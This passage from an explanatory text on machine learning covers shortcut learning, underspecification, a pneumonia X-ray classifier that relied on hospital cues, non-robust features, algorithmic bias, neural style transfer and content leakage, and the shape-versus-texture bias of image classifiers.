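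This is probably the closest evidence for the cow and camel example. Grass and sand fill most of a typical photograph, so a network may well rely on them rather than on the animal, perhaps even when a few photographs contradict a rule based on the background.

In practice, it is hard to measure a shortcut's availability separately from its correlation with the true label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of availability rose when that correlation was stronger. In Waterbirds, the most common group of land birds also acted as a shortcut, and the measure could miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another. The study concerns the theory of fairly simple networks, and neither it nor the earlier experiments show how strong these preferences are in current frontier models.

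### Underspecification

The same learning method and data can produce different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, though the models may behave quite differently under distribution shift.

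One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this rate but not β and D separately. If β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If β is 0.7 and D is 2 days, the rate is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 as well, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But if the epidemic runs its course, about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first version and about 4.5% in the second. In their simulations, the starting value of D determined which version gradient descent found.

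They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They stress-tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted versions of the ordinary test images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 models |
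|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The models differed about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their ordinary test scores barely predicted which would do best on the corrupted images. On ObjectNet, two of the models gave different answers about half the time. Still, the seed explains only a small part of the failure, because pixelation reduced average accuracy by 56 points and all the models shared most of that drop. But the experiment may understate underspecification, since changing the seed produces only some of the rules that would fit the training data.

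The choice of seed can also affect social biases. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, such as "a doctor is walking" and either "a woman is walking" or "a man is walking". All the versions did about equally well on the ordinary test, but the correlation between their gender associations for each profession and the actual share of women in that profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A weak association in one version therefore does not mean that another version will have one too.

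D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which using the unwanted cue improves the score on data like the training data. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If structural failure were the only problem, models that differ only in their random seed should all go wrong in the same way. The differences between seeds show that the training data sometimes don't determine which rule a model learns.

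### A pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals

A well-documented example of structural failure involves chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

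They trained a convolutional network on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai and kept the images from Indiana for an external test. They reported the network's performance as an AUC, the probability that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
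| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined score is higher than the score at either hospital alone, which suggests that the model uses more than signs of pneumonia. In the two collections together, about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH, so a model can rank most pairs correctly just by giving Mount Sinai images higher scores. To check this, Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the images and used only each hospital's rate of pneumonia, and it had an AUC of 0.861.

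Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell where an image came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because many other parts of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions in a sample of 100 NIH images were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in equipment, processing or image compression might explain this.

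This shows that the hospital was a useful and available cue, but a controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that the pneumonia model used it. Zech and colleagues assembled several groups of 10,000 NIH patients and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a 9.9% rate and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC was 0.899 on the hospitals' own images but only 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave AUCs of 0.849 and 0.683, respectively. Making the hospital more predictive of pneumonia therefore improved the model's measured performance at those hospitals but not in Indiana.

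The evidence that the shortcut made the model worse in Indiana is weaker. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the scores there are very uncertain, and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the original comparison, the model trained on data from both hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than models trained on NIH data alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai data alone (0.756). The clearest danger was that someone would expect the model to reach an AUC of 0.931 at a new hospital.

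Of the four sources, the objective was the main one at fault. Knowing which hospital an image came from made its label easier to predict in the pooled data, so even a perfect learner would have used that information. More images from the same two hospitals, in the same proportions, would not have changed that.

Training and testing within a single hospital may not avoid the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken in inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common in the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the researchers noticed the resulting differences only when they looked through the images afterwards.

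Some shortcuts would pass even an external test. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. This could work at any hospital that treats the condition the same way. But it would fail on new patients in an emergency department, who don't have a tube yet and most need a diagnosis.

The labels also don't fully specify what the designers intend. At Mount Sinai, an image counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the NIH or in Indiana. Zech and colleagues think the difference in pneumonia rates may be partly due to this standard and partly to most Mount Sinai images coming from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. They also note that doctors diagnose pneumonia from the patient's symptoms as well as the X-ray. For an image that might show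 pneumonia, the correct output depends on whether the designers want to predict the disease, a visible sign of it or a radiologist's willingness to mention it, which training cannot decide.

### Is a brittle cue a mistake?

If an unwanted cue does predict the labels, one could argue that the model has done nothing wrong. The best-known argument of this kind concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a classifier that got the originals right gets the altered versions wrong. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that these errors are not bugs. They claimed, according to the summary in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), that classifiers use patterns that are highly predictive but easy to disrupt. On this view, the model predicts the labels, as its designers asked.

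The argument depends on a distinction between robust and non-robust features. A feature is a number that the network computes from the image. It is useful if it tends to point towards the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst alteration to the image within a fixed small limit. Suppose one feature averages 1 in the correct direction and the worst alteration lowers it by 0.2. It still averages 0.8, so it is robust. Another feature averages 0.1, and the same change takes it to −0.1. This feature is useful on ordinary images but non-robust, because it tends to point towards the wrong label on altered ones.

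Springer and colleagues used a method devised by Ilyas and colleagues to train a model on non-robust features alone. They gave each training image a new label at random, then altered the image slightly until an existing classifier assigned it that label. To a person, the images would look like mislabelled photographs, such as a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it was right 46.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The non-robust features therefore carry real information about unaltered photographs.

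Engstrom and colleagues objected that some robust information might have leaked into the new labels. To control for this, Springer and colleagues replaced every label according to a fixed scheme, such as labeling all dogs as cats, so that the visible content of the images would mislead the new classifier. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs fell to 21.9%, which is still above chance. Leakage may explain some of the original result but probably not all of it.

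Springer and colleagues dispute a different claim, that non-robust features are unrelated to what people see. Such a feature might respond to a small part of a meaningful pattern, such as a cat's whiskers. They tested this by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 test images so that only robust features were informative. The classifier trained on the randomly relabelled images still scored between 21% and 24% on most versions of this test, about twice the rate expected from guessing. This suggests that non-robust features overlap with meaningful patterns, though much of the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs seems to come from something other than this overlap.

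Ilyas and colleagues have a good case that the model did what its designers asked, if that means optimizing the objective they gave it. An ordinary loss doesn't require a classifier to use only cues that people can see, just as the pneumonia model's loss didn't require it to ignore the hospital. But designers who intended the classifier to stay accurate under changes people can't see did not get what they wanted.

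The defence also fails when the learning method keeps a network from meeting its objective as well as it could. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues with the imperfect simple cue, the networks misclassified about 5% of test examples, even though they could have avoided every error by using other cues. Shah and colleagues think this narrow dependence on simple cues may also explain adversarial examples. When they searched for a small change that would fool a network on the images that combined a digit with a photograph, 99.3% of the change fell on the digit.

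### Is the bias in the data or the algorithm?

In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man. The tool used a network trained mainly on pictures of white people. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", as Stinson recounts. He said the same system would make everyone look African if it had been trained on a dataset from Senegal. On this view, the remedy is to fix the data.

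LeCun is probably right that different photographs would have changed which faces the tool produced, but Stinson replies that an algorithm's design can also produce bias. Her example is k-means, a common method that sorts data points into a chosen number of groups by placing a centre for each group so that points are close to their nearest centre. Suppose 50 people are at position 0 on a line, 50 at position 10, and a minority of four at position 25. With centres at 0 and 10, only the minority are away from a centre, and the total distance is 4 × 15 = 60. Giving the minority their own centre would leave one for the other hundred people, and the total distance would be at least 500. Minimising total distance therefore gives both centres to the majority, even though the data are complete and accurate. Stinson cites work by Ghadiri and colleagues, who changed the objective so that each group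 received a centre.

Stinson's other example is the grading of British school-leavers in 2020, when their exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. A statistical model adjusted teachers' grades using each school's past results. If a school had never had a student with the top grade, A*, the model could not predict one for a current student, however good that student's own record was. She argues that the unfairness came from the way the model used a school's history to limit what an individual could achieve, and not from the data, which included every school's past exam results.

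People choose datasets as well as objectives and models. A defender of LeCun's position who blames these failures on people's choices, and not on the algorithm that carried them out, therefore hasn't singled out data as the source of bias. Stinson separates where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. Finding that a dataset is skewed does not show that its collectors were careless, and a model can be biased even if the people who built it meant well.

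*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model's preference for simple rules can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's. In other cases, the data contain no errors to correct. Stinson notes that the only way to fix the data in the Toronto schools' alphabetical sorting would have been to give people new surnames.

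In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, shortcut bias depended on both the data and the model. A nonlinear network had a larger shortcut bias than a linear one trained on the same data, and changing the size or colour of the background changed how well the same network recognised birds. The gender associations in BERT came from text written by people, but their strength also depended on the random seed.

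## Bias in style transfer

Style transfer redraws one image in the style of another, for example a photograph of a street as if van Gogh had painted it. The task has no set of correct answers, so a program needs another way to measure content and style. *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016) takes both measurements from a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects. The network's learned biases therefore affect the pictures, although nobody chose those biases for style transfer.

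### The method of Gatys and colleagues

The network is VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers in five blocks. Each filter in a layer produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, which records how strongly the filter responds at each position in the image. The first layer has 64 channels, and each layer in the last blocks has 512. Gatys and colleagues keep the network's parameters fixed and work only with these responses.

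They measure content by comparing responses position by position. If P stands for the photograph's responses in one layer and F for those of the new image, then

content loss = ½ × sum of (F − P)²

over all channels and positions. They use a layer in the fourth block. An image rebuilt from an early layer's responses is almost identical to the original, while one rebuilt from a later layer keeps the objects and their arrangement but loses fine detail. When they took the content from the second block instead, the result looked like the photograph with the painting's texture blended over it.

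For style, they use the Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels is active together across the image. To get the entry for two channels, we multiply their responses at each position and add up the products. Suppose a layer has two channels and three positions, and the painting's responses are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The entries are:

- first channel with itself: 1² + 2² + 0² = 5
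- first channel with second: 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2
- second channel with itself: 0² + 1² + 1² = 2

Reversing the positions gives (0, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and the entries are still 5, 2 and 2. Reordering both channels in the same way never changes the entries, because it only changes the order in which we add the products. The Gram matrix therefore discards layout. Researchers still use it for this reason, and *Gram-MMD* (2026) applies it to judge how realistic generated images are.

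Some local structure survives because each response depends on a patch of the image, and the patches are larger in later layers. A swirl that fits inside a patch can carry over to the new image, but its position in the painting is lost.

For a layer with N channels and M positions, let A be the painting's Gram matrix and G the new image's. Then

style loss = sum of (G − A)² ÷ (4N²M²)

Gatys and colleagues average this over five layers, the first in each block. In the small example, suppose the photograph's responses are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which give the entries 5, 0 and 1. The matrix contains the mixed entry twice, so the squared differences from the painting add up to 0 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The style loss is 9 ÷ (4 × 4 × 9) = 0.0625.

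The last step combines the two losses:

total loss = α × content loss + β × style loss

Leaving the photograph as it is gives a content loss of 0 and a style loss of 0.0625. Copying the painting gives a style loss of 0 and a content loss of 1.5. With β = 1 and α = 0.001, the copy has the lower total, 0.0015 against 0.0625. With α = 0.1, the copy's total rises to 0.15, so the untouched photograph has the lower total. The image with the lowest total usually lies between the two, and the ratio of α to β determines where.

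To find that image, the algorithm starts from random noise and lowers the total loss step by step. This is similar to training, except that the algorithm adjusts the pixels instead of the parameters. A picture of about 512 × 512 pixels could take up to an hour.

*Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) made the process nearly a thousand times faster. Its method, AdaIN, shifts and scales each channel of the photograph until its mean and standard deviation match those of the same channel in the painting. If a channel of the photograph has the values (0, 2), its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the painting's channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, AdaIN turns (0, 2) into (2, 8). The second position still has the stronger response, so the photograph's layout survives. If the channel detects a certain kind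 of brushstroke, AdaIN raises its average response to the painting's level. A second network, the decoder, then turns the adjusted channels back into an image. Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on roughly 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings, but used the first layers of VGG-19 unchanged.

### Style as what the network records

In all these methods, "style" means some statistic of the network's responses. If two kinds of brushstroke produced identical responses, swapping one for the other would not change the loss, so minimizing the loss would not favor the right one. Conversely, a pattern that people can barely see may change the responses a great deal, in which case minimizing the loss strongly favors reproducing it.

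VGG-19's designers trained it to recognise and locate objects, and Gatys and colleagues suggest that this may be why it separates content from style. To recognise a dog in any light and any colour, a network has to represent the dog's identity separately from its appearance. Their guess is plausible, but it doesn't imply that the network represents appearance the way a painter or a viewer would.

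The choice of statistic also matters. *Neural Style Transfer* (2017), a review of the field, reports that channels with different means and variances can have the same Gram matrix, which makes the optimisation unstable. For example, a channel with uniform responses (5, 5) and a mean of 5 gives an entry of 50, as does one with uneven responses (1, 7) and a mean of 4. AdaIN would tell them apart, but it ignores which channels are active together. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017) proves that matching Gram matrices is equivalent to minimising one particular measure of distance between two distributions of responses. Other measures gave different but reasonable pictures, so the task itself does not make the Gram matrix the right definition of style.

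*Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Novak and Nikulin, 2016) describes how style transfer puts textures where a viewer would expect a plain background. The Gram matrix blends the whole painting into one set of statistics, so it can't record that the foreground and background have different styles. The paper attributes part of the problem to the many zeros in the matrix. A zero can mean that both features are absent, that one is absent, or that both are present but never in the same place.

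Novak and Nikulin subtract 1 from every response before computing the entries. With two positions, if both channels are (0, 0), their mixed entry changes from 0 to 2. For (2, 0) and (0, 0) it stays at 0, and for (2, 0) and (0, 2) it changes from 0 to −2. The shift also separates the channels (5, 5) and (1, 7), whose entries with themselves are both 50 before the shift and become 32 and 36. Judging by eye, Novak and Nikulin found that the shift consistently improved the pictures for most styles.

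### Why VGG works better than ResNet

Style transfer needs more than a good image classifier. ResNet-50 classifies images more accurately than VGG but stylises them worse. With ResNet-50, the method transfers colours but few of the strokes and larger textures, and the results are noisy.

Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, proposed that the cause is non-robust features, the predictive but easily disrupted patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. In one of their experiments, VGG was much worse than other networks at picking up ResNet-50's non-robust features. If a network responds to patterns that make no sense to people, matching its responses should produce pictures that make no sense to them either.

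To test this, Nakano used two copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their weights. One was trained normally and the other adversarially, which means its training images included alterations designed to fool the network. The adversarially trained copy produced far better pictures, about as good as VGG-19's, though slightly noisier and with more artefacts. Nakano describes the improvement as drastic, but the comparison depends on his own judgement, because he tried several settings for each image and picked each network's best result by hand.

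This shows that adversarial training can repair style transfer, but it leaves open whether VGG works because it is robust. Nakano doubted that explanation. VGG is only slightly more robust than ResNet, and the older AlexNet is more robust than VGG but had a reputation for stylising badly.

Ilyas and colleagues answered both points in a reply published with Nakano's article. They got AlexNet to work by using only a few early layers. They also found that the choice of network matters much more for the style loss than for the content loss, and that an ordinary ResNet is good enough for content. Since the style loss mostly uses early layers, they measured the robustness of individual layers rather than of the final classification. Their measure is the largest shift that a small alteration to an image can cause in a layer's output, divided by the typical distance between the layer's outputs for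 two different images. Lower values mean a more robust layer.

By this measure, the first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. When the researchers computed the style loss from a single layer, style transfer with VGG and AlexNet worked for early layers and failed for later, less robust ones. The adversarially trained ResNet gave reasonable results even with its last layer, so depth alone doesn't explain the pattern. The evidence for a link between robustness and style transfer is therefore fairly good, although it comes from a handful of networks.

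Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, give a different explanation based on ResNet's residual connections, which add the input of each block of layers to the block's output. When they removed these connections from ResNet-50, the pictures improved drastically. Making the network more like VGG in other ways helped a little more, but putting the residual connections back erased all the gains.

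Wang and colleagues think the residual connections matter because they create very large responses. A block's input is never negative, so whenever the block adds a positive correction to an already large response, the response grows. Only a large negative correction can cancel it, and producing one may increase the responses of other channels. In the deeper layers, a few channels then dominate. The researchers describe such responses as having low entropy, meaning they are concentrated in a few places instead of spread evenly.

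The style loss squares the error in each Gram matrix entry, so a few large entries can dominate it. If one entry is 100 and another is 1, a 10% error in the large entry adds 100 to the sum of squares, while losing the small one entirely adds only 1. The algorithm therefore reproduces a few dominant patterns and neglects the rest.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues left the network unchanged but smoothed its responses before computing the losses, using softmax, a formula that shrinks large peaks relative to small values. They showed people pairs of pictures and asked which one more closely resembled the style image.

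| Pictures compared | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet, or the same with smoothing | 17.0% | 83.0% |
| Trained VGG, or the same with smoothing | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Trained VGG, or trained ResNet with smoothing | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Random ResNet, or the same with smoothing | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| Random VGG, or random ResNet with smoothing | 23.3% | 76.7% |

Smoothing helped ResNet a lot but barely helped VGG, which is expected if VGG's responses were already fairly even. However, voters were asked only about resemblance to the style image, so the votes don't measure how well each method kept the photograph's content.

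Another finding casts doubt on whether flattening the peaks explains the improvement. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing*, found that multiplying ResNet's responses by 0.001 worked about as well as softmax. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that a small constant helps. But multiplying by a constant leaves every peak just as tall relative to its neighbours and only changes how much each part of the loss counts.

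It does raise the entropy as Wang and colleagues calculate it, because their formula depends on the size of the numbers. Responses of 0 and 10 count as almost entirely concentrated, while 0 and 0.01 count as almost even. The improvement may therefore come partly from a better balance between the terms of the loss. Li and colleagues compared only a few pictures by eye, but their result weakens the case for peaks more than the case for residual connections. The latter is based on experiments that removed the connections and put them back.

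Wang and colleagues also object to the robustness explanation. VGG with random weights stylises about as well as trained VGG, so VGG's suitability can't come from what it learned from data. This is strong evidence against the idea that VGG works because it learned fewer non-robust features, but weaker evidence against the reply by Ilyas and colleagues, since a layer could be stable under small alterations without training.

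The two explanations conflict only if each is meant to be complete. Nakano's adversarially trained ResNet stylised images well despite its residual connections, so the connections alone don't cause poor results. Removing them improved results without adversarial training, so adversarial training isn't necessary for improvement either. Both changes may work in the same way, for instance if adversarial training also evens out the network's responses. Measuring the entropy of the adversarially trained ResNet's responses could test this.

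The random networks also complicate the claim that style transfer reveals a learned bias. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so its bias toward some patterns is an inductive bias that comes from its architecture. The two copies of ResNet-50 show that training can still add to this bias, because they shared an architecture and differed only in what they had learned.

A design change that suits style transfer may harm classification. Wang and colleagues tried moving the residual connections to make the responses grow less, but one such change reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 62%, so the original design is clearly better for a classifier.

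### Losing the photograph's content

A stylised picture may also lose more of the photograph than the style requires. This is hard to see in a single picture, so in *ArtFlow*, An, Huang and colleagues (2021) exaggerated the effect. They stylised a photograph, used the result as the new content image, and repeated this with the same painting. After 20 rounds with any of three methods (AdaIN, WCT and Avatar-Net), they could hardly recognise any detail of the photograph, a loss they call content leak.

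Stylising a photograph 20 times makes small losses visible, though nobody does this in practice. If each round kept 90% of the detail, only about 12% would remain after 20 rounds. The results are also easy to judge because rounds after the first should not change the picture, which should already have the painting's style and the photograph's content.

An and colleagues identify three causes. The first is that VGG's pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps, discard some spatial information, so a decoder can't rebuild the image exactly. The second is that the loss used to train AdaIN's decoder rewards both faithful content and a good match to the paintings' style, so the decoder sacrifices some accuracy to make its output look more like a painting. To test this, they ran an image through AdaIN's encoder and decoder 50 times with no painting involved, and strange artistic patterns gradually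 appeared. This is a fairly pure example of a learned bias, since the decoder adds the look of its training paintings even when there is no style to transfer.

The third cause is the transfer step. Avatar-Net replaces each patch of the photograph's features with the most similar patch from the painting, and the original patch can't be recovered. An and colleagues call a transfer step unbiased if its output has exactly the photograph's content and exactly the painting's style, and they prove that AdaIN's step meets this definition. For example, if we subtract the mean from the photograph's responses, (0, 2), and divide by the standard deviation, we get (−1, 1). Doing the same to AdaIN's output, (2, 8), also gives (−1, 1). But in the proof, "content" means these normalised responses, which may not capture what a person would call the content of a photograph.

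Their remedy, ArtFlow, replaces the encoder and decoder with a single network in which every step can be reversed without losing information. For instance, a step might split the features into two halves and add a function of the first half to the second. Since the first half is unchanged, the network can compute the same function again and subtract it to recover the second half. With this network, content leak disappeared for AdaIN and WCT over 20 rounds. It only decreased for Avatar-Net, whose transfer step is irreversible.

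The improvement sacrificed little style. Structural similarity to the photograph (1 means identical) rose from 0.29 to 0.45 for AdaIN and from 0.27 to 0.47 for WCT. The difference between the Gram matrices of picture and painting, which measures style mismatch, fell from 0.00127 to 0.00098 for AdaIN and rose slightly for WCT, from 0.00074 to 0.00078. The methods could therefore have kept much of the lost detail and still transferred the style.

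### Copying the reference's subject

Newer methods mostly use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. The user supplies a reference image for the style and describes the new subject in the prompt. Here "content leakage" means parts of the reference image's subject appear in the new image.

In one example from *Only-Style*, Aravanis, Filntisis and colleagues (2025) used a picture of a car in the style of a vintage poster as the reference for pictures of other things, and visual elements of the car appeared in the new pictures. The method they tested, StyleAligned, uses attention to let patches of the new image draw information from patches of the reference. This carries over colour and texture, but patches that show the car also carry over parts of it.

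Weakening the reference's influence reduces the leakage but also the style. Aravanis and colleagues therefore weaken only the patches that show the reference's subject. Halfway through generation, their program checks whether any patch of the new image resembles the reference's subject more than the new one by a set margin. It then searches for the strongest influence that causes no detectable leakage. They found that no fixed strength worked for every image, since the same setting could allow leakage in one image and spoil the style in another.

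Work from 2026 suggests that this trade-off is common. In a comparison by *TRACE* (2026), the two methods with the highest style scores, StyleID and AttenST, did not have the least leakage. *TRACE*'s own method leaked the least of the stylisation methods but did not have the best style scores. More conservative methods leaked slightly less but stylised much more weakly. *Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (2026) also notes that suppressing the reference's content can remove style that a user would want to keep. Its method first learns to transfer style with the content suppressed, then adds corrections from the full reference.

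Zhou and Chen (2026), in *CLeaR*, call this the leakage-degradation dilemma. To represent the content of a reference image, they use a second image that a text-to-image model generates from a description of the reference. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and their program removes the part of the reference that points in the same direction as the content. If the content is (1, 0) and the reference is (4, 4), the remaining style is (0, 4). This works well if the first number records only content, but if it also records some of the brushwork, that part of the style is removed too.

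Different encoders record style and content differently, so Zhou and Chen combine five of them, including VGG. They look for a single image that matches the remaining style according to all five, and then use it as the reference. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected error has an upper bound proportional to

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

where K is the number of encoders and ρ measures how far their errors agree. With five encoders, this factor is 0.2 if the errors are unrelated, but 0.6 if ρ is 0.5. More encoders help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The proof also assumes that an ideal, content-free style image exists, which is just what is in doubt for many paintings.

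Zhou and Chen report that their method achieved better style and less leakage than eight earlier methods on 2,920 pairs of styles and subjects. It improved one leakage score by 60.7% and a language model's leakage ratings by about 8% over the strongest earlier method on each measure. The 60.7% figure probably overstates the improvement, because the score comes from DINO, one of the five encoders that the method optimises against. Zhou and Chen say that other encoders and AI evaluators showed consistent trends.

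Measured leakage also depends on how researchers test for it. *SafeStyle* (2026) notes that leakage is easy to miss when the old and new subjects are similar, so its test pairs 24 reference images with ten prompts about unrelated subjects. A picture counts as leaked if an encoder scores it as closer to the reference's subject than to the requested one. A train with the ears of a reference cat would probably pass, because it would still score as closer to a train. The patch-by-patch check in *Only-Style* could catch the ears, but its result depends on the margin the researchers chose.

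### Errors and matters of taste

Some of these departures are errors by almost any standard. AdaIN's decoder loses detail that nobody asked it to remove, and ArtFlow keeps more of that detail while matching the painting about as closely. Car parts in a picture of something else are also an error, because the user named a different subject.

Other cases depend on what style means. Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that it might include brushstrokes, colours, shapes, the composition of a scene and even the choice of subject. They say one can't render an image in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* without structures that resemble the stars. A leakage test that treats stars as part of the painting's subject would penalise a picture for including them, though many viewers would miss them if they were gone. Better training can't settle this, because the designers' intention is unsettled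 until someone decides whether the stars are content or style.

The balance between content and style is more clearly a matter of taste, since one user may want a faint wash of colour and another thick swirls. Gatys and colleagues set the ratio of α to β at 0.0008 for *The Starry Night* and 0.005 for Munch's *The Scream*, and they advise adjusting it for each pair of images to get an appealing result.

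It is harder to say whether ResNet's poor pictures count as an error. The algorithm matched ResNet's responses as well as it could, as its loss required. The pictures are worse only because people don't see the painting's style in them. But style transfer is meant to produce pictures that look right to people, so it is reasonable to call this an error too, and to trace it to the choice of network.

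None of the usual measures closely matches human judgement on its own. An and colleagues ran a survey that showed people the results of seven methods side by side and collected 799 votes for the result they liked best. The table gives a range for ArtFlow because the measurements cover two versions of it.

| Method | Content loss (lower is closer to the photograph) | Gram loss (lower is closer to the painting) | Votes |
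|---|---|---|---|
| StyleSwap | 2.22 | 0.00482 | 7 |
| AdaIN | 3.10 | 0.00127 | 19 |
| OptimalWCT | 4.33 | 0.00035 | 60 |
| WCT | 3.35 | 0.00074 | 64 |
| Avatar-Net | 3.35 | 0.00099 | 78 |
| LinearWCT | 2.57 | 0.00093 | 257 |
| ArtFlow | 2.58–2.80 | 0.00078–0.00098 | 314 |

StyleSwap had the best content loss and OptimalWCT the best Gram loss, but together they received only 67 votes. The two most popular methods did fairly well on both measures. Even so, more than 60% of voters preferred a method other than ArtFlow.

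## Shape and texture in image classification

Style transfer can also produce test images for classifiers. A picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant has conflicting shape and texture cues, so a classifier's answer shows which cue it relies on more. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used such cue-conflict images to compare convolutional networks with people.

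These networks could still classify images whose overall layout was scrambled, but they did badly on sketches, which have outlines and hardly any texture. Both findings suggested that the networks relied on texture, whereas many researchers had assumed that they combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects, and so recognise objects by their shape.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues use "texture" to mean a region with the same statistics throughout, such as fur or many bottles side by side. They use "shape" to mean all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its silhouette.

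They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes such as bear, bicycle, cat and clock. They also collected 48 texture images, three for each class. They kept only images that four networks trained on ImageNet all classified correctly, so that a wrong answer later would not simply mean that a network couldn't recognise the original. They then used the method of Gatys and colleagues to give the objects new textures, making five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of classes, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the shape and the texture belong to the same class, so only the other 1,200 count towards the score:

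shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a classifier's answers match the shape in 200 images, the texture in 600 and neither in 400. Its shape bias is 200 ÷ 800 = 25%, because the formula excludes answers that match neither cue. It would have the same score if its answers matched the shape in 2 images, the texture in 6 and neither in the rest.

The human participants saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions were neutral and included the sentence "There is no right or wrong answer". Ten people took part in this experiment, out of 97 across all nine experiments.

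People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top three predictions were Indian elephant, indri (a lemur) and black swan.

Geirhos and colleagues had first tried simpler tests. The networks recognised greyscale photographs as well as people did, but did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on line drawings of edges. This could be because the networks need texture, or only because they had never seen such pictures in training. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs, which makes unfamiliarity a less likely explanation. The preference for texture also appeared in a network trained on a different collection, Open Images. It was weaker when the researchers cut textures out in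 the shape of an object instead of using style transfer. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes whether the original cue-conflict images isolate texture.

### Training on stylised images

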